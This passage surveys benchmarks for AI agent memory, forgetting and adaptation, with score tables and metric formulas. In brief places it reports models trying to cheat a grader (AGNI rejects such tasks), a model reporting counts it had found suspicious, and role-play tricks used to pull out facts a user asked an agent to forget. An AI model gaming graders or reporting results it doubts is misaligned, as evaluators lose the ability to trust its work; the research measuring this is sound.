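Thirty of the 500 questions ask about something the user never mentioned, and the correct response is to say so. An LLM marks the answers, and Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

In a 2024 test, models received either the full history or only the conversations that contained the answer. GPT-4o answered 60.6% of questions correctly with the full history and 87.0% with only the relevant conversations, so having to find the facts lowered its accuracy by about 26 points. Better search would not have fixed the 13% it got wrong even with only those conversations.

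*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026) compared six setups with the same answering model, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning. STALE, in the last column, tests whether a system detects that a fact is out of date. MilaMem is the researchers' own system.

| Setup | LongMemEval | STALE |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Recent history placed in the prompt | 51.0% | 69.8% |
| Letta | 54.6% | 36.4% |
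| Mem0 | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem | 73.2% | 56.2% |

The 6.8% score without memory is about what a model would get by answering "I don't know" every time, since 6% of the questions have no answer in the history. The top three systems are within about two points of each other after a single run, so their order means little. Other developers report higher scores with other answering models, and *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives the published range as 68% to 85%. As the paper notes, every answer is a fact someone stated in the conversation, so the test can't show whether a system has understood how a person thinks.

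Placing the history in the prompt works only while it fits. On BEAM, a test with much longer conversations, this method used about 122,000 tokens whether the conversation was 500,000 or a million tokens long, so most of the history never reached the model. The method scored about 30%, while the memory systems scored between 44% and 60%.

Goel and colleagues found that memory systems gave almost no benefit when the agents worked through a series of exam problems and function calls. No system beat the setup without memory by more than 1.33 points. The problems were largely separate, so there may have been little worth remembering.

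Breaking scores down by question type can show why a design fails. Rusu and colleagues compared a plain search over saved messages with a system that breaks each message into linked people, places and events. On questions about what the assistant had said, the plain search scored 91% and the linked system 61%, probably because the links didn't preserve the exact wording.

### Feeding information in piece by piece

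Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, wanted a wider test. Their MemoryAgentBench cuts long texts into chunks and feeds them to the agent in order, as if they were successive messages from a user. It has 2,071 questions on four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval is finding a particular passage or fact.
- Test-time learning is picking up a new skill from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
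- Long-range understanding requires the whole text, for instance to summarise a novel or solve a detective story.
- Selective forgetting is dropping a fact after a later one contradicts it.

To test the last ability, Hu and colleagues paired true facts with altered versions that come later in the text, and told the agent to trust the later version. Single-hop questions need only one fact, while multi-hop questions require linking facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse died.

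Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026, with Qwen3.7-Max both answering the questions and judging the answers. The last two rows are their own systems. The "prompted" version manages its notes by following instructions, while CMI-Mem-8B is a small model they trained to manage notes.

| System | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw text | 49.3 | 7.5 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 30.7 |
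| Mem0 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 40.9 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| Prompted version | 79.2 | 50.9 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| CMI-Mem-8B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 56.7 |

CMI-Mem-8B has the best overall score only because of selective forgetting. Without that column, it averages 53.7 and the prompted version 56.4.

The forgetting column is also the least trustworthy. Suppose the text first places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and later in Rome. The memory system may correctly return "Rome", but the answering model says "Paris" from prior knowledge, and the memory system loses the point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their answering model can override planted facts in this way. They dropped the multi-hop questions because the altered facts were detectable as false, which made the scores insensitive to the quality of the memory.

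In Hu and colleagues' original multi-hop results, no memory system exceeded 7%, and the best model that read the whole text reached 28%, according to *Knowing the Store* (2026). Li and Li's own method has since reached 74% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li and Li used the shortest version of the text, about 6,000 tokens, and their method goes back to the stored text for every question.

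### Checking the notes before the answer

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, check extraction (what a system saves), updating and answering separately. They wrote long conversations for 20 invented users, along with a list of the facts a system should save and the changes it should make. For extraction, they use two main scores:

memory recall = facts saved correctly / facts that should be saved

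memory accuracy = sum of the judge's scores for all saved entries / number of saved entries

For updating, they divide the needed changes into three groups:

correct rate = changes made correctly / changes needed

hallucination rate = changes made wrongly / changes needed

omission rate = changes missed / changes needed

The same three rates are calculated for answers, with the number of questions as the denominator. An omission here is a question the system leaves unanswered because the memory is missing.

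Suppose the flight customer mentions five facts worth saving. The system saves three of them correctly and adds a nut allergy that she never mentioned. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. Later, four facts change. The system updates one correctly, gets one wrong and misses two, so 25% of the updates are correct, 25% are hallucinated and 50% are omitted. The evaluator then asks five questions. The system answers two correctly (40%) and one wrongly (20%), and has no information for the other two (40%).

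The conversations also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't react. A good system should not save the false statement. The table gives the results for histories of about 160,000 tokens. The last row comes from a later test in *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Traps ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
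|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| MemReader-4B | 96.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 94.6% | 57.0% |

No system in the original test scored above 62% on memory accuracy. In every system, entries that matched something on the reference list scored between 86% and 92%. If the judge scored all entries the same way, those that matched nothing must have averaged between 4% and 15%. Some of these were surely invented, but others may have been true and trivial, since the task also asks systems to leave out irrelevant details. A score of 62% therefore doesn't mean that 38% of a system's notes were made up.

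Most systems missed most of the changes, which helps keep the hallucination rates for updates low, at no more than 1.2%. Of the changes a system attempted, the share it got wrong ranges from 0.7% for MemOS to nearly 10% for Memobase. Mem0's recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2% when Chen and colleagues added unrelated conversations until each history reached about a million tokens.

MemOS comes from MemTensor, a company where several of the HaluMem researchers work. MemReader is also a MemTensor product, and its developers tested it themselves. MemReader saves and updates far more facts than MemOS, but fewer of its answers are correct, and 28.7% of its answers are hallucinated.

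The traps may be part of the reason. MemReader-4B ignored only 19.2% of them, so it saved most of the false statements. Chen and colleagues defined this score so that higher is better, although Kang and colleagues' table marks lower as better. A change of model may also have contributed. MemReader's answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, while the figures for the older systems are identical to those from the original test, which used GPT-4o.

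### Facts that are no longer true

A system that saves everything will also save facts that later become false. *Knowing the Store* gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. If the search finds the plan but misses the cancellation, the agent will help the user pack for a hike that is no longer happening.

Most tests look only for the right information and don't deduct anything for outdated facts beside it. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced a benchmark called Memora that does. Each question has a list of current facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated ones that it must leave out. The score is called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

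FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

λ = outdated facts on the list / all facts on both lists

MPA is the share of current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. Suppose a question has three current facts and two outdated ones. An answer that includes all three current facts but also relies on one outdated fact has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0.5. With λ = 0.4, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

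The penalty is the number of outdated facts used divided by the total number of current and outdated facts listed. It is therefore small when a question has many current facts. If there are nine current facts and one outdated one, the penalty for using the outdated one is only 0.1, even if that error puts the customer on the wrong flight.

Memora simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, and the quarterly version averages 1,991 conversations per user. The table compares GPT-5.2, which read as much of the history as fit in its context window, with two memory systems that used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. Scores run from 0 to 100.

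| System | Remembering, week | Remembering, quarter | Recommending, week | Recommending, quarter | Reasoning, week | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

The six memory systems in the full test lost about 12% of their earned credit to the penalty for outdated facts in the weekly version and 29% in the quarterly one. The penalty shrank for models that read the history directly, but only because less of the history fit in their context window, so they lost the old facts along with the new ones.

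Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers. On recommendation tasks, 16 of 25 errors came from an outdated preference. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. On reasoning tasks, all 25 errors came from missing facts, as when an agent said a user was "within budget" without adding up the expenses.

Deleting every outdated fact would leave an agent unable to answer questions about the past, such as "Where did I work before?" Li and Li therefore keep the full history and hide replaced facts only when a question is about the present, such as "Where do I work?" Without this hiding, their system's score on LongMemEval's update questions fell from 93.6% to 60.3%.

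Deleting rarely used facts seems fairly safe. Rusu and colleagues removed 9.8% of the entries in a large memory store, choosing those that were old, rarely used and poorly connected. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But accuracy was already low before the deletion, so it had little room to fall.

### Forgetting on request

Users sometimes want an agent to permanently forget a fact, such as a home address or a diagnosis. A test that only checks whether the agent still mentions the fact would give a perfect score to an agent that never saved it or that erased everything.

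In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) write two versions of every conversation. In one, the user asks the agent to forget something. In the other, small talk replaces the request. For most requests, a system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knows the fact in the second version. The benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 pairs of conversations and 135 requests. It also tests whether the system still knows unrelated facts, whether it can learn a similar new fact, and whether tricks such as role play or yes-or-no guessing can extract the deleted fact.

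| System and model | Known without a request | Forgotten on request | Other facts kept | Tricks resisted | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Full history, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 0.7% |

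A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and every question about unrelated facts in the same conversation. The best result is 1.5%, or two of 135 requests. A request to delete one fact involves roughly eleven questions, so even a system that answered each one correctly 90% of the time would pass only about 31% of requests if its errors were independent. The strict rule only partly explains the low pass rate, because the individual scores are also low.

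Many systems have no way to act on a request to forget. A plain search system saves "please forget my address" as one more message, next to the address. Other systems withhold or delete unrelated facts. The model that read the full history had nothing to delete, but it answered "I don't have that information" to many questions about unrelated facts. LangMem's 20.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna is probably due partly to poor storage as well as excessive deletion. The researchers found that it had deleted facts nobody asked it to, but an unrelated fact also counts as lost if the system never knew it in the version without a request, and this setup knew only half the facts in that version.

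Goel and colleagues ran a simpler deletion test without the tricks. Their own system, MilaMem, carried out 47% of the requests and Letta 19%, while the other three setups with memory carried out none. Mem0 can delete a record by its number, but the researchers' connection to it didn't offer this function, so its 0% may be unfair. MilaMem's 47% counts notes that are hidden from its searches but whose text is kept in a log. A user who wants a diagnosis erased would probably not call that deletion, and questioning the agent wouldn't reveal that the text was still there.

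Requests to correct a fact succeeded even less often, at most 3.7% of the time. The test questions are about facts that depend on the one that changed, and the answer must not mention the old version. If the flight customer moves from Denver to Austin, for example, the agent has to work out that her home airport has changed too.

### The model that reads the notes

Researchers usually compare memory systems by the answers a language model gives after reading each system's notes, and using a different model can change the result. *S3Mem* (2026) kept the notes fixed and changed only the model that read them. The paper's own system ranked first with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GLM-5.1.

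The choice of model affects performance on some memory questions more than others. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B the same full histories. All three did well when asked for a fact's current value, its earlier value or whether it had changed. They differed most when asked where a fact had come from or which values conflicted.

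The effect is larger when the same model also writes the notes. In BEMULA's conversations without a deletion request, LangMem recalled 92.0% of the facts with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 50.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 21.9% with Qwen3-32B. Anyone choosing a memory system should therefore test it with the model they plan to use. It also helps to run that model once with no memory and once with only the relevant conversations, as Wu and colleagues did. The first score shows how much the model gets right without notes, and the second shows how much it would still get wrong with a perfect search.

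## How is a change of strategy measured?

Adaptation means changing one's approach in response to feedback or a changed environment while keeping the same goal. An agent can remember every message and still fail to adapt, for example by repeatedly sending the wrong card number. Adaptation is hard to observe in ordinary runs because an agent whose first plan works never has to change it. Some evaluators therefore introduce an obstacle, and others search the agent's trajectories for places where it got stuck.

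### Breaking one assumption

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work at a computer's command line. It took tasks that an agent could already solve and changed something the solution relied on, without telling the agent. In one task, agents had to start a server in the background, and they usually did this with a standard command called nohup. In the changed version, nohup no longer starts servers. The instructions and the grader stayed the same, and starting the server without nohup still worked. On one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped nohup and completed the task, but on another it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

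The researchers compare three success rates. P_base is the rate on the original tasks, P_changed is the rate on the changed tasks, and P_disclosed is the rate on the changed tasks when the instructions describe the change but give no advice on how to deal with it.

adaptation gap = P_base − P_changed

disclosure gain = P_disclosed − P_changed

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

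Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones, and 80% of the changed ones when it knows about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 20 points, and its recovery fraction is two thirds.

A random change to a computer might have no effect on the task or make it impossible. The program AGNI guards against both. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times and must succeed at least once. AGNI then lists assumptions those runs relied on, such as a writable folder or a particular software version, and edits the environment so that one of them no longer holds. It keeps the changed task only if the old reference solution now fails and a revised one passes. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once in eight new attempts, and every successful attempt must include a response to the change. AGNI rejects the task if GPT-5.5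 tries to cheat the grader even once.

Seven models then attempted each version five times. The table shows success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points for two of the three task sets.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Changed | Gap | Endless Terminals, original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 | 9.1 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 | 46.6 | 29.3 | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
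| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Average | 56.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 |

The method helps GPT-5.5 by excluding tasks it never solved, but hurts it by targeting the strategies it used. The changes affected the other models too. Between 91% and 99% of runs on the changed tasks encountered the changed part, and few runs succeeded by avoiding the problem altogether.

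### Why the gap needs the base score

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did almost equally well on the changed Endless Terminals tasks, but GPT-5.5 has the larger gap between original and changed tasks because it did better on the original ones. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that is worse at the original tasks and no better at the changed ones.

Weak models can also have small gaps because their base scores are low. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap is less than half of GPT-5.4-mini's, but Mistral-Large-3 lost about 68% of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost only 39%. This relative loss is the gap divided by the base score, and it compares models of different ability more fairly.

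The relative loss also helps explain a puzzling result from training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary command-line tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. The model improved at both, but its adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Its relative loss stayed at about 80%, so the training seems to have made it better at the tasks but no better or worse at adapting. When half the training tasks were changed versions, the model solved 59.8% of the original tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones. The gap was 30.4 points, about the same as before any training, but the relative loss fell to 51%.

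### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

On the Endless Terminals tasks, every model did better when the instructions described the change. The recovery fraction averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. This might suggest that agents fail mainly because they don't notice the change. To test this, Singh and colleagues had an LLM judge go through the runs turn by turn and label how far each agent got.

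| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed the change equally often. Grok's biggest loss, about 25 points, came between noticing the change and finding its cause. Describing the change in the instructions tells the agent both that a change happened and what caused it, so the recovery fraction can't show which of the two the agent was missing. The judge was based on GPT-5.5, which may have made it better at following GPT-5.5's reasoning than Grok's.

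Stronger models can also notice a problem without finding its cause. In one task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, repeated the search and reported zeros anyway. In a separate run, GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and got the counts right.

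The models that adapted best took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on the changed tasks, while the weakest three took less than one extra turn. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. More reasoning between turns helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

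### Speed, loops and history

Building paired tasks takes a lot of work. *TIDE* (2026) proposes three measures that need less preparation. Two use only recorded trajectories, and the third requires rerunning the agent without its history. The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier.

The area under the success curve (the paper's term is Area Under Variation, or AUV) measures how quickly an agent solves tasks:

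AUV = (1 / T) × sum of (P_t + P_(t+1)) / 2 for t from 0 to T − 1

P_t is the share of tasks that the agent has solved within t turns, and T is the turn limit. Suppose an agent has solved none of its tasks at the start, 20% after one turn, 60% after two and three turns, and 80% after four. The averages of neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their sum, 1.8, divided by the four turns gives an AUV of 0.45. An agent that solves nothing until the fourth turn and then reaches 80% has the same final success rate but an AUV of only 0.1.

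In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 80.7%. Gemini's AUV was 62.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 and DeepSeek's was 59.0, so Gemini tended to finish sooner.

The turn limit strongly affects the score. If the agent in the example runs for four more turns without solving anything else, its AUV rises from 0.45 to 0.625, because it keeps getting credit for the tasks it has already solved. A high AUV is also weak evidence of adaptation, since an agent whose first plan always works will score high without ever changing its approach.

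The Loop Ratio is used to detect agents that are stuck. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, or a single action that has no effect. A loop is an immediate repeat of the same cycle.

Loop Ratio = actions spent repeating a cycle / all actions

If the flight agent sends the same wrong card number four times in a run of ten actions, the first attempt is a cycle and the next three are loops, so the ratio is 30%. The first attempt doesn't count because any agent can make a mistake once.

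The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent 32.0% of its actions in loops on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each spent at most 0.2% of their actions in loops in any of the five main environments. Loops were more common among agents that operate phones and computers through screenshots. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for example, had a Loop Ratio of 44.8% on Android tasks.

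A low Loop Ratio doesn't prove that an agent adapts well. An agent has a ratio of zero if it gives up after its first error, or if it guesses a different card number each time and never looks up the customer's profile. The paper calls a low ratio necessary but not sufficient for strong performance, but it may not even be necessary. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 59% of the tasks with a ratio of 32.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 12% with a ratio of 5.4%. Within a single model, tasks with more loops tended to have a lower AUV, but the difficulty of the task could cause both.

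The definition can also misclassify behavior. For the text environments, *TIDE* counts two actions as the same only if their text matches exactly, so it does not detect the repetition when an agent searches for "Sunday flights" and then "flights Sunday". But an agent that sensibly checks a slow page three times before it loads counts as repeating a cycle.

The Memory Index compares an agent that can read its earlier turns with one that sees only the task description and the current state:

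Memory Index = AUV with history − AUV without history

In AlfWorld, performance depended almost entirely on the history. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUV was 62.9 with it and 0.7 without it, presumably because an agent searching a house needs to know where it has already looked. On FrozenLake, where the current state contains everything the agent needs, 7 of the 17 models did worse with the history. Most of these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, but Phi-4-reasoning's AUV was 48.8 with the history and 70.7 without it, an index of −21.9. That model also did worse with the history when rearranging stacks of blocks.

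Asking models to summarise their history didn't solve the problem. In a test of four small models in five environments, summaries lowered the AUV in nearly every case. Giving agents only their most recent turns worked better, and most of the benefit came from the last five turns.

A high Memory Index doesn't show that an agent adapts, because the agent may use its history only to keep track of where it is, and not to change a failed plan. Nor is an index of zero a fault, since the task may not require any history.

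### Rules and tools that change without notice

In the AGNI tasks, the environment has already changed when the run begins. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes it partway through, after the agent has had a chance to learn how it works. The agent makes a series of decisions in a field such as finance or manufacturing, each time choosing one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch of decisions, the agent can make up test cases and see how well every action would have done.

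At some point the rule changes without warning. A new factor replaces one that used to matter, and the effect of another factor reverses. In a hypothetical factory, the right response to a machine fault at first depends on vibration and temperature. After the change, humidity matters instead of vibration, and a high temperature calls for a weaker response instead of a stronger one.

The main score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 35.1. Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores. They lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The incomplete recovery is better evidence of poor adaptation than the initial drop, because some loss is hard to avoid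 when agents aren't told about the change. An agent could detect the change early only by repeating some of its old test cases before every batch.

The researchers also ask the agent to describe the rule before the change and at the end of the run. They compare the two descriptions and score how well the differences match what really changed:

change recognition = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

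Precision is the share of the agent's reported changes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real changes that it reported. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. If there are three real changes and the agent reports one of them and one false change, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its score is 40%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7%, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and GPT-6 Luna 10.0%. In 36.3% of the runs that could be compared, the agent gave the same description both times. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than at noticing that a familiar one had reversed its effect.

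When Wang and colleagues forced agents to test more, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the main score fell slightly. They suspect that the agents choose uninformative test cases, though they did not measure the quality of the cases directly. Letting agents keep the results of their past decisions raised the average score by about nine points.

Companies are probably more familiar with changes to an agent's tools. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates services in 42 domains and takes them through six versions. From one version to the next, some tools are renamed, split or merged, and old tools may disappear or remain beside the new ones. The tools never change during a run, so the benchmark tests whether an agent adapts to changes between tasks, not whether it can recover from a change during one.

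Each task gets a score that combines success with efficiency:

task score = success × min(calls on the shortest known path / calls the agent made, 1)

Success is recorded as 1 or 0. Suppose an update merges two of an airline's tools, so that changing a flight takes three calls instead of four. If the old tools still work and the agent keeps using them, it succeeds but scores 0.75, because it made four calls when three were enough. The Improvement Discovery Rate is the average score on tasks whose shortest path has become shorter since the last version, and the Degradation Adaptation Rate is the average on tasks whose shortest path has become longer.

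Despite their names, neither rate compares an agent with its own earlier performance. An agent that has never seen the old tools can score well on both, and may even have an advantage. Qiao and colleagues tested four methods that save reusable skills from past runs, and all four raised the success rate with the first set of tools. With the third version of the tools, two of the methods had a Degradation Adaptation Rate of 0, while an agent with no saved skills reached 11.1%. Since 11.1% is one ninth, the result may rest on very few tasks, but outdated instructions could plausibly lower the rate in this way.

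The best system overall, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 42.3% of the tasks. A task counts as a success if the agent makes all the required changes to the database, even if it also makes extra ones. In the original *τ-bench*, extra changes would make the task a failure.

### Getting better with practice

An agent can also change its approach from one attempt to the next. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models in a number game. In each round, every member of a group secretly picks a number, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. The players then learn only whether the sum was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. They can't talk to each other, and they have at most 15 rounds to succeed. The human results come from an experiment published in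 2011, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Learning is measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the number of rounds a group needed in each of five successive games. A negative slope means the group got faster. With "too high" or "too low" as feedback, the human groups' slopes averaged −0.91 rounds per game, or about 3.6 fewer rounds by the fifth game. With exact feedback, they averaged −0.57. The models' slopes were mostly close to zero, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got slower by 0.89 rounds per game in one condition.

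A flat slope can come from good play as well as poor play. In small groups with "too high" or "too low" feedback, DeepSeek-V3 needed an average of 6.7 rounds when prompted to reason step by step, while people needed 9.3, so the model had less room to improve. A group that fails every game scores 15 rounds each time, so its slope is exactly zero.

The models' main problem was changing their numbers too often and by too much. Suppose three players have a sum of 40 and learn that it is 10 too low. If each adds 10, the sum jumps to 70. If each then subtracts 20, it falls to 10, further from the target than when they started. The group would have succeeded at once if one player had added 10 and the others had kept their numbers. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for an entire game with exact feedback, but no model ever did.

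More recent work shows that agents can learn from repeated tasks if they keep a record of them. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks, such as bugs in one software project or questions about one database. They scored each new task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. An agent that started fresh each time succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. The same model reached 49.4% with the best method of keeping records of past attempts in its context, and 51.6% when its weights were also updated.

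The agents with records needed fewer lookups and finished sooner, but they also often skipped inspecting the current task or checking their work. This shortcut helped on average because the environment stayed the same. If an update had renamed a database column, an agent that relied on its records without looking would have noticed later than one that checked.

### Stable or stuck?

An agent that fails to adapt can still get high consistency scores. Suppose that on every run, the flight agent responds to a rejected card number by resending it until it runs out of turns. Its tool calls and failures are identical from run to run, so its trajectory similarity and outcome consistency are both perfect. A better version that looks up the profile on some runs and asks the customer for the number on others would have lower trajectory similarity, and if it succeeded on only some of those runs, its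 outcome consistency would be lower too.

Changing strategy often doesn't necessarily help an agent. Maini and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number in the guessing game, and tested versions from different points in the training. The original model changed its number almost every round, and the final version hardly ever did. The versions in between often solved the most games.

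The conflict between consistency and adaptation mostly disappears if the evaluator treats them as separate questions. The environment has to stay the same between runs to measure consistency, and something in it has to change to measure adaptation. An agent can do well at both. For instance, an evaluator could calculate pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task on all five runs, for the changed AGNI tasks. A high value would mean that the agent adapts reliably, whichever steps it takes, while an agent that repeats a broken plan would score 0.

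### Separating a needed change from an arbitrary one

A test for adaptation has to establish that the old plan stopped working. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when it adds unexpected events to existing tasks. Its grader has to reject a solution to the original task that ignores the event and accept a solution that responds to it. When the event is turned off, the new grader has to give the same verdicts as the original one. Any requirement that the event doesn't affect still applies.

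That last condition matters because an agent can change too much. Yang and colleagues distinguish a change to the task from a change to the plan. If a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the task has changed and the grader should check for the new time. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, the agent needs another room but may not change the time. Likewise, if the 3:40 p.m. flight sells out, the flight agent should look for another one that lands before 6 p.m. or tell the customer that there is none. Booking the 8:15 flight would be a change of plan that abandons the goal.

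The researchers used these tasks mainly to train models. After training, the small model Qwen3.5-2B went from completing 3.0% of tasks to 70.3% on CostBench, where the price and availability of tools change during a run. Some of that gain probably came from learning to use the tools at all, since the model completed almost no tasks before training.

A test also needs cases in which the agent should keep its plan. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) suggest checking that an agent's behaviour changes after a relevant edit to its input and stays the same after an irrelevant one. They have not yet tested the idea on real agents, but it is easy to turn into a score. In an invented flight-booking example, the relevant edit is that the chosen flight sells out, and the irrelevant one is that the search results list the same flights in a different order.

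| Agent | New plan when the flight sells out | New plan when only the order changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes course | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always changes course | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Changes course when necessary | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The rate for the irrelevant edit includes the agent's ordinary variation between runs, so subtracting that rate leaves the part of the change in strategy that the sold-out flight caused. The evaluator still has to check that the new plan works.

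Upreti and colleagues also propose inserting different kinds of errors into tool results to see whether the agent's response fits the error. If the airline's system rejects a date because its format is wrong, the agent should correct the format and use the same tool again. If the tool can't change this type of ticket, the agent should try another tool or hand the customer to a human colleague. An agent that just resends the request in both cases isn't adapting to the error, and neither is one that hands over the customer in both cases, since it could have corrected the date itself.

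## How far can these scores be trusted?

Most hallucination rates for agents depend on LLM judges, which make mistakes. Evaluators usually check a judge by asking people to label some of the same items and counting how often the judge agrees with them. Even with a perfect judge, a score can be misleading if the sample is small, the tasks contain errors or the simulated user behaves oddly.

### How often do judges agree with people?

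For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues compared three judges with human marks on 160 samples. Their own judge, o4-mini, matched the human mark in 75.6% of cases. On hallucinated actions alone, agreement ranged from 78.9% for o4-mini to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the other disagreements don't affect the hallucination rate because they only confuse "faithful" with "incomplete". But the rate also depends on how often the judge marks a sound action as hallucinated, which these figures don't include. When the researchers reran o4-mini with some randomness, it repeated its earlier mark only 82% to 85% of the time.

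The *HALLUHARD* judge agreed with human annotators about whether the cited source existed for 97.0% of claims, and about whether the source supported the claim for 87.9%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The judge's higher figure for whether sources existed doesn't show that it checks references better than a person, because Fan and colleagues compared it with the annotators' consensus and seem to have left out the claims the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge. The percentages fit a sample of about 100 claims with those removed. All the claims came from ten answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims could be different.

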